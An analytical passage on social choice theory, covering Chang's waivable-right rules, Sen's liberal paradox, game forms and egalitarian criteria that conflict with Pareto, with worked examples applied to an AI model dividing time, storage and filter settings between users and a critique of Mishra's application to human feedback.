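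Kaplow and Shavell are right about the principles they set out to criticise. The comment doesn't help a designer who wants to rank A above B, because A and B belong to the same profile and a rule like egalitarian equivalence ranks them equally. But the comment does more than correct a definition, because some theories of fair division, which are among the main theories of fairness, satisfy every Pareto principle while letting something other than utility, such as the total stock of goods, influence who gets what. A designer who wants to divide the assistant's time fairly between two users can therefore accept the Kaplow–Shavell theorem in full and still use a fairness rule.

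### Chang's F* and F**

Chang had tried for more in 2000, with two rules that satisfy weak Pareto and can still rank A above B. Both make precise his idea of a right to the fair option that people can waive if everyone gains. They start from a fairness criterion F, which ranks all the options but sometimes violates weak Pareto. His first rule, F\*, applies to a finite menu. If one option is fairest, it works like this:

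1. Find the option that F ranks highest. Everyone is entitled to it.
2. If no other option on the menu is better for everyone, put it first and all the others below it.
3. Otherwise, put the options that everyone prefers to it above it, and the rest below it.
4. Repeat these steps within each group until every option has a place.

Further steps deal with ties for the fairest option.

F\*\* is a similar rule that can also handle infinite menus. It begins with F's complete ranking and uses a welfarist criterion to break ties. If an option is better for everyone than one or more options ranked above it, F\*\* moves it to just above the highest of them. F\*\* then repeats the procedure among options that end up in the same place.

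Suppose F ranks options that keep the file private above options that disclose it. The menu contains A with (5, 5), the disclosure B+ with (5.01, 5.01), and a second disclosure with (4, 7). F\* ranks B+ above A because both users prefer B+, and it ranks the second disclosure below A because user 1 would refuse it. F\* therefore gives user 1 a protection that the tie-breaker does not.

Chang offers the two rules as counterexamples to the claim that fairness and weak Pareto always conflict, without claiming that either is ideal. He also expects them to differ little from F in practice, because in a whole population somebody will nearly always prefer the fairest option to any given alternative. That is plausible for legislation but not for an assistant with two users, who may often both prefer another option to the fairest one.

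The protection can prevent large gains for others. If F ranks an option with (5, 5) highest, user 1 can block one with (4.99, 100). Kaplow and Shavell imagined a society where the richest man could veto a change that would save everyone else from starvation. Chang replies that this example depends on an unreasonable F, since a reasonable one would not rank mass starvation as fairest. The reply is fair, but it means F must weigh people's interests sensibly before F\* can work.

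### A cycle, and choices that depend on the menu

A simpler rule follows weak Pareto where it applies and fairness otherwise. This rule can produce cycles, as it did in the earlier example with private files. The next example has three options, and a higher fairness score is better.

| Option | Utilities | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| x | (5, 5) | 1 |
| y | (6, 3) | 2 |
| z | (4, 4) | 3 |

Both users prefer x to z, so weak Pareto ranks x above z. Weak Pareto does not apply to the other two pairs, so fairness ranks z above y and y above x, which completes the cycle.

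One way out is to choose the fairest efficient option, where an option is efficient if no other option on the menu is better for everyone. When all three options are available, z is inefficient because x is better for everyone, and y is fairer than x, so the rule picks y. When only y and z are available, z is efficient, and the rule picks it. Chang describes how to turn this rule into a full ranking by putting the chosen option first, deleting it from the menu and starting again. The table compares that ranking with F\*.

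| Menu | Fairest efficient option first | F\* |
|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | y, x, z | x, z, y |
| x and y | y, x | y, x |
| y and z | z, y | z, y |
| x and z | x, z | x, z |

Both rules avoid cycles on any given menu, but how each ranks two options can depend on what else is on the menu. Adding x reverses the order of y and z under the first rule, and adding z reverses the order of x and y under F\*.

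F\* can also change its ranking when the menu stays the same. Suppose z now gives (4, 6) instead of (4, 4). User 2 no longer prefers x to z, so F\* ranks z first, then y, then x. This reverses the order of x and y, although everyone's utilities under both are unchanged. The multi-profile theorem excludes this dependence across profiles.

The Borda count, a common voting rule, behaves in much the same way. In the first section's example with 23 voters, it puts Z narrowly ahead of Y, with X last. If X withdraws, Y beats Z by 13 votes to 10. Arrow thought that removing a candidate should not change the order of the rest, and he saw a practical advantage in comparing two options without studying all the others.

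Chang's defence is that an option can matter without being chosen, because it can determine what people are entitled to. If z is available, user 2 can insist on a utility of at least 4 and so object to y, which offers only 3. Both users prefer x to z, so they give up z for x. If z is not available, user 2 has no such objection to y. Similarly, someone negotiating a contract can use a rival offer to get better terms without ever accepting that offer.

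This defence works for F\* but not for the rule that chooses the fairest efficient option. That rule eliminates z because both users prefer x, but then selects y over x. User 2 ends up with 3, although z was available, fairer than y and better for user 2. User 1, who gets 6 from y and 4 from z, could propose x just to eliminate z. Dependence on the menu is a fault here because x changes the result without giving anybody a claim to anything.

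F\* is open to manipulation too. If z is available, both users get 5. If it is not, user 1 gets 6 and user 2 gets 3, so each has a reason to influence whether z counts as available. Kaplow and Shavell object that it can be costly to find out what is feasible, and that people may spend money to change it. Chang replies that the decision to investigate is itself a social choice, which F\* can rank like any other. If everyone would rather accept x than pay to find out whether z is possible, F\* ranks accepting x higher.

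An assistant that picks from a few draft answers faces a more basic difficulty, since chance may determine whether a draft like z exists. User 2's entitlement would then depend on what the model happened to write. A designer could let F\* consider every answer the assistant could have given, but these would be hard to list. Considering every imaginable option would remove the dependence on the menu, but users could then claim things that nobody can provide. Chang's argument therefore works best where people can agree on what is feasible, as when dividing a fixed amount of storage or working time. Even there, the assistant cannot follow F\* by scoring each option separately, because the order of x and y depends on z.

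## Individual rights and the liberal paradox

A designer can avoid the theorems discussed so far by giving up Pareto indifference, continuity or independence, but none of these moves avoids the liberal paradox, an older result about individual rights. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can satisfy weak Pareto for all possible preferences and also let two people each decide one private matter. This result is separate from Sen's later objections to Pareto indifference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited it among the reasons for giving him the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics.

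### The theorem and its proof

The theorem keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted preferences and weak Pareto, and adds a third called minimal liberalism. This third condition requires that at least two people each have one pair of options for which the social ranking must follow their own preference.

Sen had in mind pairs of options that differ only in something private, such as the colour of a person's own walls, but the proof works for any pairs. It shows that every rule that meets the three conditions produces a cycle for some preferences. The result does not require full transitivity, because a cycle already leaves no best option.

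Suppose Ann decides between x and y, and Bob between z and w. Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x. Anyone else may have either ranking.

1. Ann prefers x to y, so x ranks above y.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so y ranks above z.
3. Bob prefers z to w, so z ranks above w.
4. Everyone prefers w to x, so w ranks above x, which completes the cycle.

If the two pairs share one option, three options are enough for a cycle. If Ann and Bob decide the same pair, the rule fails whenever they disagree about it.

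*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of lecture slides on Sen's article, gives a version with weaker rights that work in one direction only. A user might be able to insist on keeping a file private, but not on disclosing it. The conflict remains unless the two rights favour the same option or exclude the same option. It also remains if the rule only has to pick an option, without ranking the others. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the theorem for such rules, with at least two people and more than two options. In a cycle, someone's right or a unanimous preference counts against each option, so the rule cannot pick any of them.

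### Who reads the book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would rather not read it, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him even more. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get more enjoyment from Prude's discomfort at reading it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
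| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

If each person decides about his own reading, the social ranking must put "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", as Lewd prefers, and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", as Prude prefers. But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so weak Pareto ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads" and makes the social ranking cyclic.

The example contains no money, lotteries or small improvements, so giving up continuity does not remove the cycle. Neither person is indifferent between any two options, so Pareto indifference never applies. The cycle also arises within a single profile, without any comparison between different sets of preferences.

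Sen's theorem can make weak assumptions elsewhere because the rights it assumes are very strong. Suppose the utilities of Prude and Lewd are (5, 0) if nobody reads the book, (4, 5) if Prude reads it and (1, 3) if Lewd reads it. Prude would gain only 1 unit by not reading, and Lewd would lose 5, but minimal liberalism still lets Prude decide. A designer could instead rank options by total utility and add a bonus for "Lewd reads", where each person does as he likes about his own reading. Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so weak Pareto requires the bonus to be below 5, the difference between the two options' totals of 9 and 4. The liberal paradox therefore affects a designer who wants people to have full control over private matters, but not one who only wants to give that control some weight.

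### Whether minimal liberalism describes liberalism

Many critics accepted the proof but denied that liberals hold anything like Sen's condition. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, a historical review, follows two main debates about it up to the 1990s. In the first, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism contains no general presumption in favour of free choice when it affects the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called a principle limited in this way an "empty box". He argued that it never conflicts with Pareto only because it demands nothing beyond what Pareto already demands, and that it would protect people's freedom to read a book or wear a dress only if nobody objected.

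A recent result has the same limitation. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a condition called Liberalism is compatible with a Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain. The condition lets a person decide between two plans only if everyone else has the same utility under both, whatever happens. The condition gives nobody a right in the book example, because each person cares what the other reads.

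In 1975, D. K. Osborne argued instead that weak Pareto and a liberal principle can never clash, because weak Pareto applies only when people agree and a liberal principle is needed only when they disagree. Sen replied that this was a logical error. Each comparison in the book example uses only one of the principles, but the three comparisons together form a cycle.

Changing the account of freedom does not necessarily avoid the paradox either. Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that this conception of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox. List adds that republicans cannot easily avoid it by assuming that people's preferences are less likely to cause it.

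### Waivable rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Under his rule, a person waives a right if exercising it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome they like no better than the one the right would have prevented.

In the book example, Prude has a right not to read. But if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right to read, and Prude likes that less than reading the book himself. So Prude waives his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because "nobody reads" is his last choice. The ranking is then "Prude reads", "Lewd reads", "nobody reads", which contains no cycle. Gibbard proved that everyone can have rights that can be waived in this way without conflict with weak Pareto.

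Kaplow and Shavell also trace the paradox to forbidding people to waive their rights when everyone would gain. Many liberals would agree that such a ban is odd. Chang quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who holds that people should be protected from unwanted interference in their own sphere but may still trade away their control over it. On this view, Prude and Lewd can sign a contract in which Prude reads and Lewd does not. Allowing such waivers removes the conflict with weak Pareto but does not show that rights are unimportant, because waivable rights still settle cases where the people who hold them disagree, as Chang's F\* shows.

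Sen objected that when rights and Pareto conflict under Gibbard's rule, the rights always give way, so preferences about other people's lives override preferences about one's own. Chang replies that this happens only when the same person holds both preferences and considers the first more important. Prude cares more about what Lewd reads than about what he himself reads, and stopping him from acting on this preference would be paternalistic.

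Sen also pointed out that the contract would be hard to enforce, since Lewd could not be sure that Prude was really reading. This may prevent the trade, but as Chang notes, it does not show that the trade would be bad if it could happen.

A third objection is that Lewd might refuse the trade even if it would make him happier, because he thinks that what Prude reads is Prude's business. Chang answers that Lewd then does not prefer the trade, all things considered, so Pareto does not require it. Sen resists this answer because he measures utility by happiness or desire instead of by choice. If both men would be happier with the trade, a Pareto principle based on happiness still favours it, whatever Lewd chooses.

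Chang has the stronger argument in this exchange about the Pareto principle's appeal. He imagines a society of one person, who would enjoy a book but refuses to read it for moral reasons. A Pareto principle for happiness ranks reading it higher, yet few people would think her refusal needs correcting. But the case also implies that waivable rights satisfy only a Pareto principle for choices. A system that estimated its users' happiness and acted on those estimates could override people who had decided to leave each other alone.

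Gibbard's rule has a related practical weakness, because it infers a waiver from people's rankings without asking Prude whether he agrees. Barry's defence depends on actual consent, which people can give or refuse for reasons that their rankings do not show. Consent also differs from weak Pareto when more people are involved. If a neighbour dislikes the contract, weak Pareto no longer favours it, but Prude and Lewd may still be free to sign it.

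### Preferences that people do not want to impose

One can also keep the rights as they are and change which preferences the rule counts. Chang considers a ranking that ignores preferences about other people's lives. It places "Lewd reads" first, because Lewd then reads and Prude does not, as each wants for himself. This ranking still violates weak Pareto if the principle applies to all preferences, since both would rather Prude read than Lewd. The conflict disappears if the principle also ignores preferences about others, but this overrules what both people want overall.

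Kotaro Suzumura proposed a less intrusive version in 1978, based on a suggestion of Sen's. The paradox disappears if at least one person respects everyone's rights and wants only those of their own preferences that fit these rights to count. Suppose Lewd is such a person. He would still enjoy Prude's discomfort, but he asks for his ranking to be treated as "Lewd reads", then "nobody reads", then "Prude reads". The only remaining unanimous preference is for "nobody reads" over "Prude reads", which is consistent with Prude's right. The rule can therefore adopt Lewd's revised ranking without a cycle. One such person is enough in any population, provided that the rights do not conflict with one another, because weak Pareto applies only when everyone agrees.

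This works by respecting a person's own view of which desires should affect others, but it requires someone this tolerant. A developer who writes a rule in advance can't assume that one of any two users will be. In a large population somebody probably will be, but then one person's tolerance blocks many changes that everyone else wants. Chang adds that the objector could be a third party with no connection to the book. The objection would mean only that weak Pareto no longer requires the trade. Whether the objector can stop the trade depends on who has which rights.

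### Rights as limits on choice and as permitted actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what society may choose, rather than as part of a social ranking. When people exercise their rights, they fix some features of the world, and a social ranking can guide only the choices that remain. If Prude refuses to read and Lewd insists on reading, the only option left is "Lewd reads". The ranking can still place "Prude reads" higher, as weak Pareto requires, because nobody uses it to decide who reads.

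This removes the cycle, but the result is still an outcome that both people like less than another. They can improve on it only by agreeing to trade. Nozick accepts such losses as a consequence of taking rights seriously.

Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed the idea using game forms. A game form lists each person's permitted actions and the outcome of each combination of those actions. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) stresses that a game form is not a game, because it includes no preferences. In this approach, a right is a permission to act. Ann's right over her walls means she may paint them white or blue, whatever anyone thinks of the result.

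Gaertner and his co-authors used an example about shirts to argue that treating a right as the freedom to choose one's own action fits ordinary rights better than Sen's condition does. Suppose Ann wants her shirt to match Bob's, but they dress separately. She picks white, expecting him to do the same, and he picks blue. Ann would have preferred both shirts to be blue, which differs from the actual outcome only in the color of her own shirt. Under Sen's condition, the outcome therefore violates her right, even though she chose her shirt freely.

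Gibbard had already found a related difficulty in 1974. If Ann always wants to match and Bob always wants to differ, then for every combination of shirts one of them would prefer to change. A ranking that gave each of them the final say over their own shirt would form a cycle even without weak Pareto. A game form avoids this problem because it lets each of them choose a shirt without ranking the combinations.

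The conflict with Pareto returns when people act on their permissions. The book example is a slightly awkward illustration because the two private matters are not independent. As *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes, at most one person can read the single copy. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob have separate accounts with an assistant, and each decides whether a filter removes swear words from their own chats. Ann gets 1 unit of utility if her own filter is on and 2 if Bob's is on. Bob gets 1 if his own is off and 2 if Ann's is off.

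| Ann's filter | Bob's filter | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | (3, 0) |
| on | off | (1, 1) |
| off | on | (2, 2) |
| off | off | (0, 3) |

Ann is better off with her filter on whatever Bob does, by 3 to 2 or by 1 to 0. Bob is better off with his filter off whatever Ann does, by the same margins. If they choose separately, each gets 1, although both would get 2 if they swapped settings. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person's best action leads to a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

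The developer can give Ann and Bob these switches without contradiction, because the switches do not produce a ranking. But the developer cannot guarantee that users will avoid an outcome they all like less than another possible one. Sen raised this objection to game forms in 1992. A game form also does not determine who should have which switch, and a developer who decides this by ranking the results faces the original problem again.

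A trade would be easier to enforce here than in the book example. The assistant could lock both settings after Ann and Bob agree to swap, so neither could change back. This avoids Lewd's problem of checking whether Prude reads the book, but it also means that Ann can no longer turn on her own filter if she changes her mind. A liberal who thinks people can waive their rights still has to decide how long a waiver should last.

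### Mishra's application to human feedback

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating annotators as voters who rank a model's outputs. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule is best, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use. Mishra also infers from Sen's theorem that no democratic method can build a model that respects every user's private preferences, and therefore recommends that developers aim to align models with particular groups or tasks.

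The paper illustrates the second inference with two annotators and three outputs about a political party, X. Output 1 calls X fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 says X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description. Annotator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B's preference decide between outputs 1 and 3 and between outputs 2 and 3, and concludes that the result is inconsistent.

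But these rankings do not produce a cycle. The example lacks a right for A, and B's two decisions give the order 2, 3, 1, which is B's own ranking. This order respects the only preference that both annotators share, which is for 3 over 1. Following just one annotator never violates Pareto, contrary to what Mishra says, because whatever everyone prefers is also what that annotator prefers.

Copying the book case can repair the example. A's ranking already matches Prude's, with output 3 in the place of "nobody reads". If B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, and A decided between 1 and 3 while B decided between 2 and 3, there would be a cycle. But B is supposed to feel strongly that X is not fascist, and this ranking would make the output that calls it fascist B's favorite. Lewd has a reason for his similar ranking, because he enjoys the thought of Prude reading, but B has no such reason when the output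 is a statement about a party.

This mismatch arises because the example contains no private matter. The model may give its answer about X to thousands of people, so the choice between two answers is not either annotator's own, as a decision about their own walls would be. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) argues that Sen's condition makes sense when options specify personal matters, but not in settings where they do not, such as surveillance policy. For those settings, it proposes a condition that requires respect for justified objections, and finds this condition easier to combine with unanimity. An annotator who thinks an answer is unfair to X may well have a justified objection, but not a right to decide the answer for everyone.

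Mishra gives a more suitable example of a student who does not want to encounter racist language from an assistant in the classroom. If this preference concerns only the student's own chats, it resembles a private matter in Sen's sense. But the conclusion that any model trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension" goes well beyond the theorem. Sen proved that for any rule some preferences cause a conflict, not that all preferences do or that every user loses when a conflict occurs.

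In the filter example, the conflict arises only when Ann and Bob both care more about each other's chats than about their own. Suppose instead that each gets 2 units from having their own filter as they like it and only 1 from the other person's. If both choose for themselves, they get (2, 2), while swapping would give them (1, 1), so each controls a private matter and neither wants to trade.

### One model, several models and private settings

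A single model that treats all users alike faces a simpler obstacle, which arises even without weak Pareto. The filter must be on for both Ann and Bob or off for both, and since they disagree, one of them loses control. Personal settings remove this obstacle, and so would Mishra's narrower models, with a filtered model for Ann and an unfiltered one for Bob.

But narrower models do not avoid Sen's theorem where it does apply. With the preferences in the table, separate models give Ann and Bob (1, 1), though both would rather have each other's model. Building models for different groups respects private choices, but everyone may sometimes prefer another arrangement. The problem can also recur within each group, since two people are enough to cause it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the choice between general and specialised models only as a trade-off,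 in which general models have wider uses but struggle to adapt to ethically complex requirements in particular fields.

Sen's theorem also bears on which preferences a developer collects. Chang reports the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that a democratic vote combines what people want for themselves with what they want for others, and that nobody can reliably separate the two afterwards. Dworkin concludes that some liberties need protection as rights against the majority. Annotators' comparisons have the same ambiguity. Someone who marks an answer without swear words as better may want such answers in their own chats, or may not want anyone to get answers with swear words. Developers could reduce the ambiguity by asking separately what annotators want for themselves and what they want for others. This would also show how often people have the intrusive preferences that the paradox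 depends on.

They would still have to decide whether those preferences should count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. For example, a recommendation system that increases engagement, as its developer intended, but also increases political polarisation is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Most people would want the harm to others to count in this case. But Bob's assistant also affects Ann if she is upset merely to know that it swears. A developer who counts her distress in full may have to turn on Bob's filter, while one who lets Bob decide has to exclude some of the effects that social alignment is supposed to include.

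## Fairness and equality criteria that conflict with Pareto

A welfarist ranking such as maximin can give great weight to equality of utilities. Many ideas of fairness instead concern what people receive or how an institution treats them. An egalitarian may want two users to get similar shares of an assistant's working time, and a regulator may want a company to treat equally qualified applicants alike. Such criteria can conflict with Pareto when people want different things, and giving up continuity does not remove the conflict.

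*The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) begins with a case where Pareto and equality do not conflict. If income is the only good and everyone wants more of it, a ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours moving income from a richer person to a poorer one as long as the move does not reverse their positions. For example, moving 3 units turns incomes of (10, 2) into (7, 5), and a rule that adds up the square roots of incomes ranks the second distribution higher, by 4.88 to 4.58. With several goods, Pareto and equality can still be compatible if everyone has the same preferences, but conflicts arise when preferences differ.

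### Dominance after swapping bundles

Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant's working time and storage. A bundle (a, b) gives a person a hours and b gigabytes. Ann cares more about time, and her utility is 3a + b. Bob cares more about storage, and his utility is a + 3b. These utilities represent each person's own preferences, and none of the examples compares Ann's utility with Bob's.

Permutation dominance ranks one allocation of goods at least as high as another if the first allocation's bundles can be reassigned among people so that everyone has at least as much of every good as in the second. The criterion is impartial because it ignores who holds which bundle, and it requires no information about people's preferences. But it can rank an allocation above one that everyone prefers.

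| Option | Ann's bundle | Bob's bundle | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (7, 7) |
| q | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (9, 9) |

If Ann and Bob swap bundles in p, each has more of both goods than in q. Permutation dominance therefore ranks p at least as high as q, while weak Pareto ranks q above p because both people prefer q. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that such a conflict can arise whenever at least two people have different preferences. The contradiction concerns a single pair of options, so no ranking can satisfy both conditions, even one that is neither continuous nor transitive. Brun and Tungodden also discussed the conflict in a 2004 paper on theories of justice that do not rely on welfare.

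Allocation p contains more goods than q, but the conflict also arises between allocations of the same goods. If Ann and Bob swap their bundles in p, each has a utility of 13 instead of 7. Weak Pareto ranks the swapped allocation above p, but permutation dominance must rank the two equally because they contain the same bundles.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy still see a use for comparing bundles directly when reliable information about preferences is unavailable or would be wrong to use. A black market in kidneys, for instance, reveals how little some poor people would accept for a kidney, but they doubt that an analysis of welfare should take this into account.

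### Gibbard and the difference principle

Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the worst-off group in society. Rawls measured people's positions by primary goods rather than utility. These are things people need whatever their plans in life, such as income, wealth and the powers that come with positions of authority. Since there are several primary goods, the principle requires an index that combines them.

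Rawls thought weighting the goods would be fairly easy, because better-off people usually have more of each good that is unequally distributed. The weights would then matter only within the least advantaged group, and one could ask which combinations of goods a representative member of that group would prefer. Arrow replied that weighing several goods against one another is in principle as difficult as comparing different people's utilities.

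Even the easy part of Rawls's proposal conflicts with Pareto. In 1979 Gibbard showed that requirements of equality run into this conflict if they rely on the judgment that a person with more of every good is better off. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, finds the source of the problem in the index itself, before anyone uses it to rank societies. Suppose that the index follows this judgment when it compares two people, and follows a person's own preferences when it compares two bundles for that person. With Ann and Bob's preferences it goes round in a circle:

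1. Ann with (2, 5) is better off than Bob with (1, 4), because she has more of both goods.
2. Bob with (1, 4) is better off than he would be with (5, 2), because he prefers it by 13 to 11.
3. Bob with (5, 2) is better off than Ann with (4, 1), because he has more of both goods.
4. Ann with (4, 1) is better off than she would be with (2, 5), because she prefers it by 13 to 11.

Applying the difference principle requires identifying who is worst off, but no consistent index can do this while respecting both people's own preferences and the judgment that someone with more of every good is better off. Fleurbaey explains that someone with more of everything may have a mix of goods that suits them badly, while someone with less may be close to their ideal mix.

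A Rawlsian could reply that justice is about fair shares of goods and that people are responsible for their own tastes. This position is coherent, but it requires an index that ignores preferences, at least if the index is continuous. Under such an index, Bob counts as better off with some bundles that he likes less. Comparing people's opportunities instead of their bundles doesn't avoid the problem. Fleurbaey proves a similar result for the sets of bundles people can choose from, since a larger set may contain little that suits the person who has it.

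### The Paretian egalitarian

Fleurbaey and Trannoy also consider a more cautious criterion, which extends the Pigou–Dalton principle to bundles of goods. It applies when one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some. If the first person gives the second some goods and still has at least as much of every good as the second afterwards, the transfer is an improvement.

The next four options show how this principle conflicts with Pareto indifference.

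| Option | Ann's bundle | Bob's bundle | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (4, 0) | (13, 2) | (12, 19) |
| y | (5, 1) | (12, 1) | (16, 15) |
| x′ | (1, 9) | (1, 6) | (12, 19) |
| y′ | (2, 10) | (0, 5) | (16, 15) |

In x, Bob has more of both goods than Ann. If he gives her one hour and one gigabyte, the result is y, where he still has at least as much of each, so the transfer principle ranks y above x. In y′, Ann has more of both goods than Bob, and the same gift from her to him results in x′, which the transfer principle ranks above y′.

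But Ann and Bob are each indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′, so by Pareto indifference x ties with x′ and y ties with y′. No transitive ranking can include both ties and also rank y above x and x′ above y′.

With different numbers, weak Pareto is enough for a contradiction, even if the transfer principle only requires the result of a transfer to rank at least as high as the original.

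| Option | Ann's bundle | Bob's bundle | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | (4, 0) | (12, 2) | (12, 18) |
| w | (4, 1) | (12, 1) | (13, 15) |
| v′ | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (11, 17) |
| w′ | (3, 5) | (1, 5) | (14, 16) |

Bob's gift of a gigabyte turns v into w, so w ranks at least as high as v. Ann's gift of an hour turns w′ into v′, so v′ ranks at least as high as w′. Both people prefer v to v′ and w′ to w, so by Pareto v ranks strictly above v′, and w′ strictly above w. Together, these rankings imply that w ranks strictly above itself, which is a contradiction.

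The argument compares only these four options and uses no small improvements, so it holds whether or not the ranking is continuous. It also holds if Pareto takes priority and the transfer principle applies only to pairs that Pareto doesn't rank. The economist Koichi Tadenuma suggested priority rules of this kind in 2002 for Pareto and another fairness criterion. Here, Ann gains and Bob loses in the move from v to w, so Pareto doesn't rank the pair and the transfer principle applies. Only Pareto ranks v and v′. Since the two criteria never rank the same pair in opposite ways, the cycle is the same whichever has priority.

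Because v and v′ contain different total amounts of time and storage, an assistant dividing fixed totals between two people would never have to compare them. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that in this case a ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and the transfer principle, although it may leave some pairs unranked. With three or more people, the conflict arises even when the totals are fixed, because the combined share of two people can vary while a third person's share makes up the difference.

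### Equality along a reference line

Fleurbaey and Maniquet avoid the conflict by applying the demand for equality only to bundles on a reference line. A simple choice is the line of bundles with equal quantities of both goods, such as (3, 3) and (4, 4). For any other bundle, one finds the equal-quantity bundle that the person considers equally good.

A bundle (k, k) gives Ann a utility of 3k + k = 4k and also gives Bob 4k. Ann's utility of 12 in x equals her utility from the bundle (3, 3), so her measure is 3. Bob's utility of 19 gives him a measure of 4.75.

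| Options | Ann's measure | Bob's measure | Lowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x′ | 3 | 4.75 | 3 |
| y and y′ | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If a ranking gives priority to the worse off, it places y and y′ together above x and x′. The ranking is transitive and satisfies weak Pareto, because a bundle a person prefers always has a higher measure. If it follows leximin, it also satisfies strong Pareto.

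This method gives up the transfer principle for bundles off the line. In y′ Ann has two hours and ten gigabytes, while Bob has no time and five gigabytes, yet the ranking places x′, the result of a gift from Ann to Bob, below y′. Most of Ann's bundle is storage, which she values little, so the measure puts her only slightly ahead of Bob. This will not satisfy an egalitarian who cares about shares of goods regardless of tastes. The principle still holds on the line. If Ann has (5, 5) and Bob has (3, 3), a transfer that gives each of them (4, 4) raises the lowest measure from 3 to 4.

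Fleurbaey shows that a Paretian cannot keep much more than this. Suppose an index respects everyone's preferences, whatever they are, and also counts one person as better off than another if they have more of every good and both people's bundles belong to some set. Unless the set is just a few scattered points, one of any two bundles in it must contain at least as much of every good as the other. The set can therefore be a rising line, but not a wider region.

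The method also gives up independence, because comparing two options requires knowing how people rank them against bundles on the line. Fleurbaey proves that, empty bundles aside, an index of individual positions must count everyone as equally well off if it satisfies Pareto indifference and independence and uses only how people rank bundles. Dropping Pareto indifference allows an index of goods that ignores preferences, dropping independence allows reference lines, and using more than rankings allows comparisons of utility.

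Fleurbaey uses an example about equal shares to defend dropping independence. Suppose Ann would prefer an equal share of all resources to what she has, while Bob prefers what he has. If people have a claim to an equal share, this is a reason to consider Ann worse off than Bob. Independence doesn't allow this reason to count, because the equal share isn't one of the bundles being compared.

But within one profile the method is still welfarist, as the 2003 comment on Kaplow and Shavell allowed, so it ranks x and x′ equally even though the bundles are very different.

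### Who chooses the line

The choice of line can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference bundles contain three gigabytes for every hour, so each has the form (k, 3k). Such a bundle gives Ann 6k and Bob 10k. Ann's and Bob's measures are 2 and 1.9 in x, and about 2.67 and 1.5 in y. Bob is now worse off in both, and x ranks above y.

Ann prefers y and Bob prefers x, so each has a reason to argue for the line that supports their favourite. A line with plenty of storage favours Bob because it makes him look worse off. He values its bundles highly, so a small bundle is enough to match what he has. If a developer lets users vote on the line, they may just continue their dispute about the goods.

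The line through the total resources seems neutral, and it gives the shares that egalitarian equivalence compares. It works well if the total is fixed, but here the total is (17, 2) in x and y and (2, 15) in x′ and y′. If the line changes with the total, the lowest shares are about 23% in x and 30% in y, so y ranks above x. They are about 40% in x′ and 32% in y′, so x′ ranks above y′. These rankings are the same as those of the transfer principle, and together with Pareto indifference they bring back the cycle. To keep the ranking consistent, one must fix the line in advance, even for comparisons between a world with plenty of time and one with plenty of storage.

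Critics have long objected that such measures leave the choice of reference to the researcher. In *Consumer welfare beyond GDP*, Germain (2025) tries to derive the reference from principles of equal opportunity. Under the laissez-faire principle, if everyone has the same resources and faces the same prices, it is best to let each person choose freely and to redistribute nothing. Under the compensation principle, if two people with the same preferences swap bundles, the result is equally good.

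Germain proves that these principles conflict with separability when people can face different prices. Separability requires that people who get the same bundle under both options not affect how the options rank. The conflict remains if laissez-faire only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, provided that the ranking satisfies weak Pareto.

Germain keeps equal opportunity and limits separability to comparisons between economies with the same aggregate resources. These principles then determine the reference, which measures each person's welfare in money at common prices that reflect the average purchasing power in the economy. The researcher therefore has less discretion, although someone still has to choose the principles. People who neither gain nor lose can still affect the ranking, because their incomes and prices help determine the average.

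### Tax weights that reflect fairness

Saez and Stantcheva's method of weighting taxpayers can produce a cycle much like the one for Ann and Bob. Sher gives an example with three equally large regions and a libertarian weight that rises with the tax a person pays. Nobody can move between regions. Earning an income of z takes effort worth z²/2, so people earn 1 if the tax rate on extra income is zero and nothing if it is 100%.

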